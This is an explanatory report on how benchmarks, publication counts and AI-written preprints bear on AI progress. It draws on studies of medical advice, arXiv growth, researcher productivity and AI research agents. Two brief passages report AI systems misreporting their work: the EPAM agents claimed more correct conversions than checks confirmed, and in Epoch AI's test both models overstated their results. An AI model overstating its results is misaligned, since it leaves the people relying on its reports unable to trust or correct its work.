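These results are strong evidence that AI systems have become much better at forecasting. The bots predict real events, so readers don't have to infer real-world performance from a benchmark. The evidence covers questions that people can state precisely and settle within months. A bot's results depend not only on its model but also on how its builder has it search for news and combine several forecasts. If a bot can find human forecasts or betting odds online, some of its accuracy may come from them.

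### Medical questions and real patients

A model that answers medical questions well may still be of little help to people who ask it for advice. Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, tested this with Payne and other colleagues in a randomized study, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

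| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Many left out important symptoms, and the models often offered several possibilities that participants had trouble choosing between.

The researchers also tested the models on matching questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. In some cases, a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. The questions contain all the relevant facts, so they don't test whether a model can get those facts from a worried person.

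When a second language model played the patient in place of the participants, the simulated patients did better than the real people had, and their results were also a poor guide to how real people would do. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but MedQA would not reveal that improvement.

### Which benchmarks have researchers checked?

Coding benchmarks have been studied the most. Higher scores have accompanied real improvements in coding, but they overstate how much work a model can finish alone. There is less evidence about composite indexes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Six models are too few to show much about whether the index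 ranks models correctly for such work.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) used nearly the full method on multiple-choice tests of common sense. It compared benchmark scores with performance on other language tasks, controlling for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks. It also predicted each model family's results from those of the others. Other researchers had revised the benchmarks to fix flaws, but the revised versions ranked models in much the same order and did not predict performance on the other tasks substantially better. Correcting a test's mistakes is still worthwhile, but it doesn't make the test a useful predictor if it measures the wrong thing. Both this study and Zhu's, which predicted one benchmark from eleven others, used test results as outcomes, so neither shows whether benchmark scores predict performance in a workplace.

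A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing models on its own work, but it then needs a reliable way to check the results. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests at the software company EPAM Systems. In one, AI agents converted database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL. The researchers checked 216 converted pieces against a real Oracle database and could confirm only 108 as correct, fewer than the system itself had reported. A language model that judged the conversions changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, so it could not have replaced the database check.

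Results didn't always carry over, even between similar systems. One change to the instructions improved the sorting of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points in one installation, worsened it by 3.4 points in a second and had no effect in a third.

None of these studies relates the scores of dozens of models to an independent outcome at work. AI companies are best placed to do this because they can record which model attempted each delegated task and whether it succeeded. Naam wants them to publish more of this data. For this comparison, the data would have to cover similar tasks for every model, including tasks that researchers now do themselves because they expect the agent to fail.

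## What does growth in the number of AI papers show?

Unlike a benchmark score, which comes from a model, a publication count comes from the people who study and build models, so it bears on capability only indirectly. The growth is large. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) searched 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences for those about language models.

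| Year | Papers about language models | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | |
| 2020 | 1,105 | 120% |
| 2021 | 1,595 | 44% |
| 2022 | 2,027 | 27% |
| 2023 | 3,854 | 90% |
| 2024 | 7,109 | 84% |

### Categories, keywords and a model's judgment

The crudest way to count is by subject category. On arXiv, the main preprint site for AI, authors choose one or more categories for each paper. For *LLLMs* (2025), Kostikova, Wang and colleagues began with 227,257 preprints from four arXiv categories, which cover language, machine learning, AI and computer vision. A category doesn't show whether a paper is about language models, and cross-listing can inflate a total. If two categories have 100 papers each and share 30, adding them gives 200 papers when there are only 170. Kostikova and colleagues also collected conference papers, and kept both versions when a paper was also a preprint.

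They then searched titles and abstracts for 90 keywords, and about a quarter of the papers matched. Some keywords, such as "commonsense reasoning", are older than today's language models. People read 445 of the matching papers and found that 62 did not mention language models.

Keywords can also miss papers because the vocabulary changes quickly, so Xia and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify each paper by its title and abstract according to their criteria. They don't report checking its classifications against human ones, and even a low error rate would matter in the early years. Suppose the model wrongly accepted 1% of about 25,000 unrelated papers each year. Those 250 papers would be half of the 2019 total but less than 4% of the 2024 total.

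The method used to count papers affects the growth rate as well as the total. In a keyword count, the share of arXiv papers about language models rose 3.5-fold, from 11% in 2022 to 38% in early 2025. When Kostikova and colleagues also had a language model judge the abstracts, the share rose nearly eightfold, though the two comparisons may not start in the same month of 2022.

Relabeling is harder to correct for. A team that used to translate text with a purpose-built network and now uses a language model adds to the count, even though it still works on translation. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of arXiv papers with a matching keyword grew 4.8 times, while the total in the four categories grew 1.6 times. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers changing their subject, their tools or their vocabulary, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed.

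### Conference totals up to 2026

Counting every paper at a fixed set of conferences avoids having to judge what each paper is about. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, a tenfold rise. One of the five, IJCAI, did not take place in 2014, so the 2014 figure is too low. If IJCAI had added 400 papers that year, the rise would have been about 7.5-fold.

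Growth has continued since. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, report 7,896 main-track papers for NeurIPS, 6,352 for ICML and 5,355 for ICLR. These three conferences published 19,603 papers in 2026, 63% more than all five had in 2024. The first NeurIPS, in 1987, had 90 papers.

Conference totals also depend on how many papers the organizers accept. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) describes a study of 24,661 ICML submissions, which implies an acceptance rate of about 26%. At 35%, ICML would have accepted about 8,600 of them. Space can matter too. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals and explained the differences between its three host cities partly by the number of rooms available.

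### Why the doubling time can't be compared with capability

From 2019 to 2024, the number of papers about language models doubled on average every

60 months × ln 2 / ln(7,109 / 503) = 15.7 months,

or about 16 months. This is a rough figure, since annual growth ranged from 27% to 120%. With the invented error rate above, it would be about 13 months.

Growth in the number of AI papers can't be meaningfully compared with growth in AI capability, because nobody knows how much capability a paper adds, and the amount surely differs from paper to paper. METR's time horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 months, more than four times as fast as the number of papers, but doubling the length of a task from one hour to two is not comparable to doubling the number of papers from 500 to 1,000.

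Most capability measures don't have a natural growth rate. If a model improves from 90% to 95% on a test, its correct answers rise by about 6% but its errors fall by half. Percentage increases are also meaningless on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, because its zero point is arbitrary.

A paper may also report a failure. Kostikova and colleagues found that papers on the limitations of language models increased even faster than papers on language models in general, and made up more than 30% of them by early 2025. These papers most often addressed limitations in reasoning. The share depends on what counts as a paper on limitations. Of the 445 papers that people rated, 108 discussed a limitation in at least moderate detail, and another 169 mentioned one briefly, for example to justify a new method. Documenting a failure can help researchers fix it, but if a technology kept disappointing its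 users, researchers would also write many such papers.

### What counts measure well

Publication counts are much better evidence about researchers than about models. They show what researchers pay attention to, roughly how much labor goes into it, and how far a method has spread. Xia and colleagues report that by 2024, papers about language models made up more than 60% of the program at the main language conferences, around 20% at machine-learning conferences and around 10% at conferences on computer systems. Theory conferences had the fewest. A university could use these figures to decide which courses to offer.

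Counts can also show how researchers' interests change within months. Sokolov and Kogan, who write for the cloud company Nebius, compared the abstracts at ICLR in April 2026 with those at NeurIPS in December. The share that mentioned coding agents more than doubled, while the share that mentioned chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, fell by about 40%. Some of the numbers are small. The number of papers on GPU kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on its chips, rose from 6 to 22.

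A count of papers must be adjusted for team size to measure labor. At NeurIPS, 21% of papers on agents had ten or more authors, compared with 7% of all papers, so the number of agent papers understates the work that went into them.

The papers have probably become more dependable, too. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the number of reproducible papers, those whose conclusions an independent team could confirm, grew nearly 24-fold, from about 305 to about 7,265. The rise in openness is well established, but the 24-fold figure is not, because it assumes that 86% of papers with open code and data are reproducible. That rate comes from an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven such papers, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about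 49% to 97%.

### More effort for the same progress

If papers mostly measure effort, their growth indicates faster progress only if each unit of effort yields as much as before. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), tested this in several industries with the equation

growth rate of the technology = research productivity × number of researchers.

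For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity, as they define it, fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. Judging progress by the number of researchers would have suggested that it had become 18 times faster, although its pace had stayed steady.

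The finding depends on measuring progress in percentages. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 and going from one billion to two billion are both doublings, but the second adds far more transistors, so it may not be surprising that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues also did not study language models. Still, chips show that research effort can multiply without progress accelerating, so a tenfold rise in AI papers is not by itself evidence that AI progress is accelerating.

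Publishing more papers might slow a field's progress. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish more papers a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already highly cited, and new papers are less likely to ever become highly cited. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on work they already know, so a promising new idea struggles to get attention.

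Citations measure attention, however, and a list of famous papers can be stable because the ideas in them are right. AI has grown enormously since 2021 while its models improved quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Chu and Evans's theory. But most leading models still rely on the transformer, a network design from 2017, and Chu and Evans would predict such an entrenched canon.

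### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) that the range of topics in AI preprints had stopped widening, and that research involving companies was less varied than purely academic work. In June 2024 François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress toward general AI by five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn nearly everyone away from other ideas.

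Readers can check part of this claim by using the figures Kostikova and colleagues published to count the papers that contained none of their 90 keywords.

| Conference | Papers without a keyword, 2022 | Papers without a keyword, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ACL (language) | 738 | 433 |
| EMNLP (language) | 852 | 429 |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 951 | 1,586 |

In language research, the number of papers on subjects other than language models fell, though relabeling may account for some of the drop. The number of such papers grew by two thirds at ICLR and by 24% across the four arXiv categories. So language models crowded out other work in language research, but not in AI as a whole. These counts don't show whether the most talented people or the largest budgets moved to language models.

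Later results count partly against Chollet's view. GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, his own foundation's test, so researchers who concentrated on language models were evidently not wasting their time. But nobody knows what other ideas would have achieved with the same funding, and a tiny model did respectably on ARC-AGI-2.

### Research that companies keep to themselves

Chollet's other reason was that OpenAI had led the major laboratories to stop publishing their frontier research. Rankings by number of papers are consistent with this. Xia and colleagues report that Google ranked first or second for papers on language models every year from 2019 to 2023, and that by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua and Zhejiang were among the leaders. They interpret the change as growing strength in academia, but it would also appear if companies did as much research as before and published less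 of it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides direct evidence of secrecy. Evaluators with unusual access studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. It described its deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that description is accurate, the missing results are among the most valuable, and a count of papers omits them while including thousands of minor results.

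Some finished models also stay private. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes three unreleased Anthropic models. The newest scored 186.3 on the company's internal capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. To give outsiders a better view, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power, but not the number of papers.

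### Direct estimates of progress in methods

Researchers can measure how much less computation a model needs to reach the same performance, instead of counting papers about new methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. It also found that growth in computation had contributed more to performance than better methods had.

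A count of AI papers combines work on methods whose benefits depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one technique saves a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. An academic team that could afford only the small run would report a minor improvement.

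Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a different account of recent years in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argues that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Both accounts may be right, since Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' data end in 2023.

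Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. 机器之心 reproduces the figures alongside scores on the company's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

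The first two models had the same loss, yet the second scored 10.5 points higher. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that the loss measures. OpenAI's models show the same pattern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149.

This is better evidence about methods than any number of papers, because it concerns what the models can do. But the index is Anthropic's, and the limit of 10²⁶ operations applies to single training runs. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies also use it for experiments and to generate training data. Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may therefore come from computation outside the final run.

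Direct measures can also show different rates of acceleration. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but that measures of capability have not sped up to match. Researchers haven't settled on an explanation.

A count of AI papers leaves out algorithms that companies don't publish. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, points out that Anthropic has not published which new algorithms each Claude model uses or how much each one contributes, so outsiders can't check which methods were responsible for the company's gains.

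## What does the rise in papers written with AI show?

Researchers also use AI to write papers on subjects that have nothing to do with AI. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as in September 2024. If AI now does much of the work behind these papers, their number might reflect its capability in a way that a count of papers about AI can't. Showing this would require evidence that AI caused the rise and that the additional papers are any good.

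### Two breaks in arXiv's growth

In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, the physicist Contaldi (2026) searched arXiv's monthly totals for sudden changes in growth. In simplified form, the model is

ln N = a + b × t + Σ cⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ) + month term + weekday term + error,

where N is the number of submissions in a month and t is time in years. Steady percentage growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and b is its slope. At each break τⱼ, the slope changes by cⱼ. The month term allows for seasons that are busy every year, and the weekday term for the fact that some months have 20 weekdays and others 23. Two breaks in April 2020 and April 2021 absorb the effect of the pandemic.

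Adding breaks almost always improves the fit, even if growth never really changed. Contaldi therefore compared versions of the model by

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + p × ln n,

where n is the number of months, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and p is the number of parameters. A lower value is better. With about 200 months of data, each additional parameter costs about 5 points, so a break has to reduce the errors enough to pay for itself. Adding one break after the pandemic lowered the BIC by 83, and adding a second lowered it by another 41.

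Before these breaks, submissions had grown by about 9% a year. The first break came in mid-2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, and Contaldi can't separate it from the recovery after the pandemic. The second came between December 2025 and February 2026.

To find out how much of this came from the boom in AI research, Contaldi removed every paper listed under computer science. The number of remaining papers grew by only 8.1% a year from 2022 to late 2025, so chatbots had no visible effect on the volume of other research during that time. After November 2025, their number rose well above its trend.

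| Papers | Yearly growth, January 2022 to November 2025 | Above that trend, December 2025 to September 2026 | Growth in January–September 2026 on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without a computer science listing | 8.1% | 17.1% | 27.6% |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 26.5% | 43.6% |
| Statistics | 10.0% | 26.1% | 38.3% |
| Quantum physics | 12.3% | 17.7% | 33.6% |
| Condensed matter physics | 5.7% | 12.3% | 17.1% |
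| Astrophysics | 7.5% | 8.8% | 14.3% |
| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | −12.0% | −3.4% |
| Computer science | 24.2% | 5.5% | 33.0% |

The main AI category was slightly below its trend, which Contaldi takes as a sign that the new surge is separate from the AI boom. But that trend was growth of 47% a year, which few fields could sustain for long. AI tools may have added papers in that category too while the boom was slowing.

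Mathematics changed most. Authors submitted 3,945 mathematics papers without a computer science listing in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later. Contaldi split this rise into parts with the identity

papers = authors × papers per author / authors per paper.

The number of different authors in the month rose from 8,267 to 13,536, papers per author rose from 1.11 to 1.27, and authors per paper fell from 2.33 to 2.09. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in authors accounts for 67% of the growth in papers, higher output per author for 18%, and smaller teams for 15%.

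These figures are good evidence that the rise is spread across many people, but one month is too short to show whether more people are writing papers. Suppose 12,000 mathematicians each write one paper a year, alone. About 1,000 names appear in any month. If each starts to write two a year, nearly 2,000 names appear, although nobody new has joined.

### The evidence for agents

In the last quarter of 2025, developers released several AI models that could work on their own for long periods, writing text and code and running the code. The second break followed two to four months later. Adding a third break anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 made the statistical model worse, so earlier releases had no comparable effect on the total.

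The pattern across fields also fits. A mathematician or theoretical physicist can finish a paper at a desk, whereas an experimenter has to wait for a telescope or a particle collider. In high-energy physics, theorists and experimenters attend the same conferences and have similar publishing habits, but growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. However, both groups were about 15% above trend. The experimental trend was nearly flat and noisy, so the comparison with trend is weak evidence.

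Single-author papers increased by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Papers with several authors rose by only 33% and 13%. In quantitative biology, single-author papers rose by 44% even though the field's total fell. One explanation is that an agent now does work that used to require a student or a colleague. Experimental particle physics, which Contaldi used as a control, had no lasting shift of this kind, but it has only about 200 papers a month, so its figures fluctuate. Single-author papers there fell by 11% in 2025 and rose by 28% in 2026.

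Some details fit less well. In a survey that Contaldi cites, economists and other social scientists were the most likely to use a popular coding agent, and mathematicians the least likely. Contaldi suggests that how well the tools do a field's main task matters more than how many people use one product. This is plausible because a mathematician can get a proof from a chatbot without a coding agent, but nobody predicted the pattern. When Contaldi looked for a single break in each field, the best date was December 2024 for economics and May 2025 for statistics, both before the new agents. The rise in single-author mathematics papers also seems to have begun a little early, around September 2025.

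Agents are the most likely explanation for most of the surge, but the data can't prove it because submission records don't show who used an agent. The evidence is the timing of the surge and the differences between fields. An unrelated change that affected desk-based research in early 2026 would produce the same pattern, although Contaldi knows of no such change.

The records contain nothing about the quality of the papers either.

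For Contaldi's own paper, Claude Opus 5.5 collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours, with about 60 interactions from Contaldi. Contaldi estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week. Contaldi chose the questions, reviewed the analysis and took responsibility for the result.

### Output per researcher

If AI makes writing papers easier, individual researchers should publish more once they start using it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). They built a detector of AI-written text from the differences in wording between abstracts written before ChatGPT and GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They treated the month of an author's first flagged abstract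 as the month that author started using AI, then compared the author's output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

AI adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The often-quoted range of 24% to 89% comes from splitting authors by name and location. The lowest figure is for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, and the highest is for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This difference would make sense if AI mostly saves people the work of writing in a second language.

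Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) argue in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this way of dating adoption produces a rise in output even if AI has no effect. For example, a researcher who never uses AI might be equally likely to post two papers or none in any month, for an average of one. A useless detector flags each paper at random with a probability of 20%.

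In 100 typical months, a researcher has no papers in 50 and two papers in each of the other 50. The detector flags neither paper in 32 (64%) of the two-paper months. So 82 months have no flag, and they contain 64 papers, an average of 0.78 per month. The month before the first flag must be one of these 82, but the months after it can be of any kind, so they average 1 paper. The researcher's output therefore seems to rise by 28%, from 0.78 to 1, although nothing has changed.

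Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 such authors, with more realistic output, 1,000 times. A standard test found a significant rise after "adoption" in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% when they chose the adoption dates at random. They then rebuilt the original analysis from arXiv data and found an average rise of about 43%. Next, they replaced the detector with rules unrelated to AI. Treating the first abstract with a common word such as "data" as the adoption date gave a rise of about 45%, and random flags gave about 35%. The original type of detector gave about 12% even on papers from before ChatGPT. *PNAS* has since published the comment, according to RITM, Renault's research center.

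Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the effect is real but too small to explain their result. The size of the false rise depends on how many papers the detector flags. Their detector flagged about 15%, while Renault and colleagues randomly flagged 10%, 20% or 30% of papers and got false rises of about 17%, 36% and 55%, respectively. A fair comparison therefore needs random flags at the detector's own rate. Kusumegi and colleagues made this comparison and several others that the dating problem can't bias in the same way.

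| Comparison | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Original estimate for arXiv | 36% |
| Rise beyond that from random flags at the same rate | about 13% |
| Authors flagged in 2023: early 2024 against early 2022 | 17% |
| New adopters against authors not yet flagged, including future adopters | about 7% |

The 7% is probably too low, because some authors in the comparison group later adopted AI and may also have become more productive. The 17% may be too high because, without a comparison group, it would include any general rise in submissions. When Kusumegi and colleagues repeated both comparisons on data from before ChatGPT, they found no effect.

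AI use is still linked to higher output, then, but the link looks much smaller than in the original figures. As Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, it also doesn't prove that AI caused the additional papers, since researchers may turn to AI when they already have a lot to write up. Contaldi's totals also fit a modest effect better than a large one. If adopters had written a fifth of the papers outside computer science and then raised their output by 36%, the total would have grown by an additional 7% or so, but growth in those fields stayed close to its usual rate until late 2025. All the data on individuals come from before the newer agents, so they are weak evidence about the surge of 2026.

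### How much of the text does AI write?

Detectors can estimate how common AI-written text is, whether or not AI leads people to write more. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applies two detectors to the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers. Alpha uses word frequencies to estimate the share of AI-written text in a collection. Pangram, a commercial program, judges each text separately. The table gives their estimates for computer science, where "review papers" include surveys of existing research and position papers.

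| Type of paper | Alpha, 2023 | Alpha, 2025 | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both detectors show a steep rise, but their estimates for review papers in 2025 differ by 15 points, so the trend is more reliable than either estimate.

Elazar and Antoniak checked the detectors on papers from 2020 to 2022, almost all of which people must have written without a chatbot. Pangram flagged none of them. Alpha put the AI-written share at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the others, so the researchers corrected its later estimates. If a detector never misses AI-written text, the correction is

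true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate).

A measured share of 30% for review papers would become (0.30 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or about 19%. The correction assumes that the detector still makes mistakes at the old rate, which could be wrong if people have picked up words that chatbots use often.

Detectors can also miss AI-written text that an author has edited heavily, and they need updating as new models appear. A flagged abstract doesn't show whether a person or an AI did the research. A detector may flag the abstract of a chemist who spent two years in the laboratory and asked a chatbot to polish the wording, but miss one by someone who had an agent do the whole analysis and then rewrote the text.

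Other academic writing shows a similar rise. Contaldi cites a study of US doctoral dissertations in science and engineering that found AI-generated text in 1.7% of abstracts in 2023 and in 29% in the first five months of 2026.

### arXiv's monthly limit

arXiv relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions, and it has tightened its rules several times to protect their time. In October 2025 it stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science, citing the amount of AI-written material. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that there were almost six times as many AI-written papers of other kinds, because review papers are a small part of the total. In 2026 arXiv began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and later announced one-year bans for people who submit AI "slop", according to Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media.

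Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has let each person submit only two new papers per calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once. Rejected papers count toward the monthly limit. Boboris, who announced the rule, calls it a stopgap while the site improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast one person could produce independent papers, and moderators dealt individually with anyone far above it. September's submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests.

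arXiv permits the use of AI if authors disclose it and the work meets its standards. Its complaint, as Gault reports, is about papers with little content, single studies that authors have split into several papers, and dense AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers and take up far too much of the moderators' time, which delays everyone else.

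In Contaldi's mathematics data, prolific authors do not appear to be the main source of the growth. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had at least one author with three or more papers that month. The rule could have blocked at most that share, because each of those authors could still have submitted two papers, and co-authors could have submitted others. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the rule by taking turns. Dietterich may still be right about the moderators' time, because a few authors can create much of the moderators' work even if they contribute little to the growth.

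Submissions to arXiv kept rising in the limit's first month. The server received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays, and 52% more than in October 2025. Submissions might have risen further without the rule, and one month is too short to judge the rule's effect. If growth slows later, readers can't tell from the total whether researchers wrote fewer papers or the rule kept some out.

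### When experts judge the research

Readers can no longer take polished writing as a sign of good research, though it used to be a weak one. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to appear later in a journal or at a conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Renault and colleagues' objection doesn't affect this result, because it doesn't depend on when authors adopted AI.

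A more direct test is to give an agent a research problem and have experts judge the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose results were still unpublished, so the agents could not recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally answered the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer strictly. Still, the agents could evidently complete the technical work without producing research that specialists would accept.

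In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models a measurable goal, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had saved 20 hours of training, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol's would have saved 3 hours and Claude Fable 5's about 24 minutes. Both models overstated their results.

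Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the problem. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so it's impossible to tell how much of their improvement came from that exposure. To test whether AI can make discoveries, researchers will keep needing discoveries that aren't yet public.

Both studies set a high standard, since most published papers don't introduce a leading new method. An agent that fails these tests may still be able to write an acceptable paper on a narrower question. At the other extreme, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. Williams reported that several proof-checking programs confirmed the result.

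### Counting papers and counting checked results

If someone had posted the two rejected projects and Epoch AI's overstated ones, a count of submissions would have included them all as new papers. Counting only results that have passed a check would avoid this. The check might be a computer verifying a proof, an independent team repeating an experiment, or specialists reading the work closely.

But a count of checked results can also mislead, because it depends on how much checking people do. Suppose a field produces 4,000 papers one year. Its reviewers have time to check 1,000 thoroughly, and they find 600 of those sound. The next year the field produces 8,000 papers, and the reviewers again check 1,000 and find 500 sound.

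| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Checked and found sound | 600 | 500 |
| Estimated number of sound papers, if the checked ones were a random sample | 2,400 | 4,000 |

The raw count of papers doubled and the count of checked results fell by a sixth, while the number of sound papers probably rose by two thirds. Checking a random sample of papers each year would give a better estimate of that number than either count. It would still count minor and major results equally unless the reviewers also rated importance.

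Checking already seems to be falling behind. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 scientists in the United States and Britain estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

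The gap between 41% and 25% is too large to be due to chance in a survey of this size, but the answers are the scientists' own impressions, and two of the three organizations behind the survey develop AI. The estimate of time saved is the less trustworthy figure, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. People can probably judge more accurately whether their list of untried experiments has grown.

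Reviewers have also begun to use AI for some of the checking. Contaldi cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews at a major machine-learning conference in late 2025. A model reviewing a paper may overlook mistakes that a similar model made in writing it, so acceptance after such a review is weaker evidence that the work is sound.
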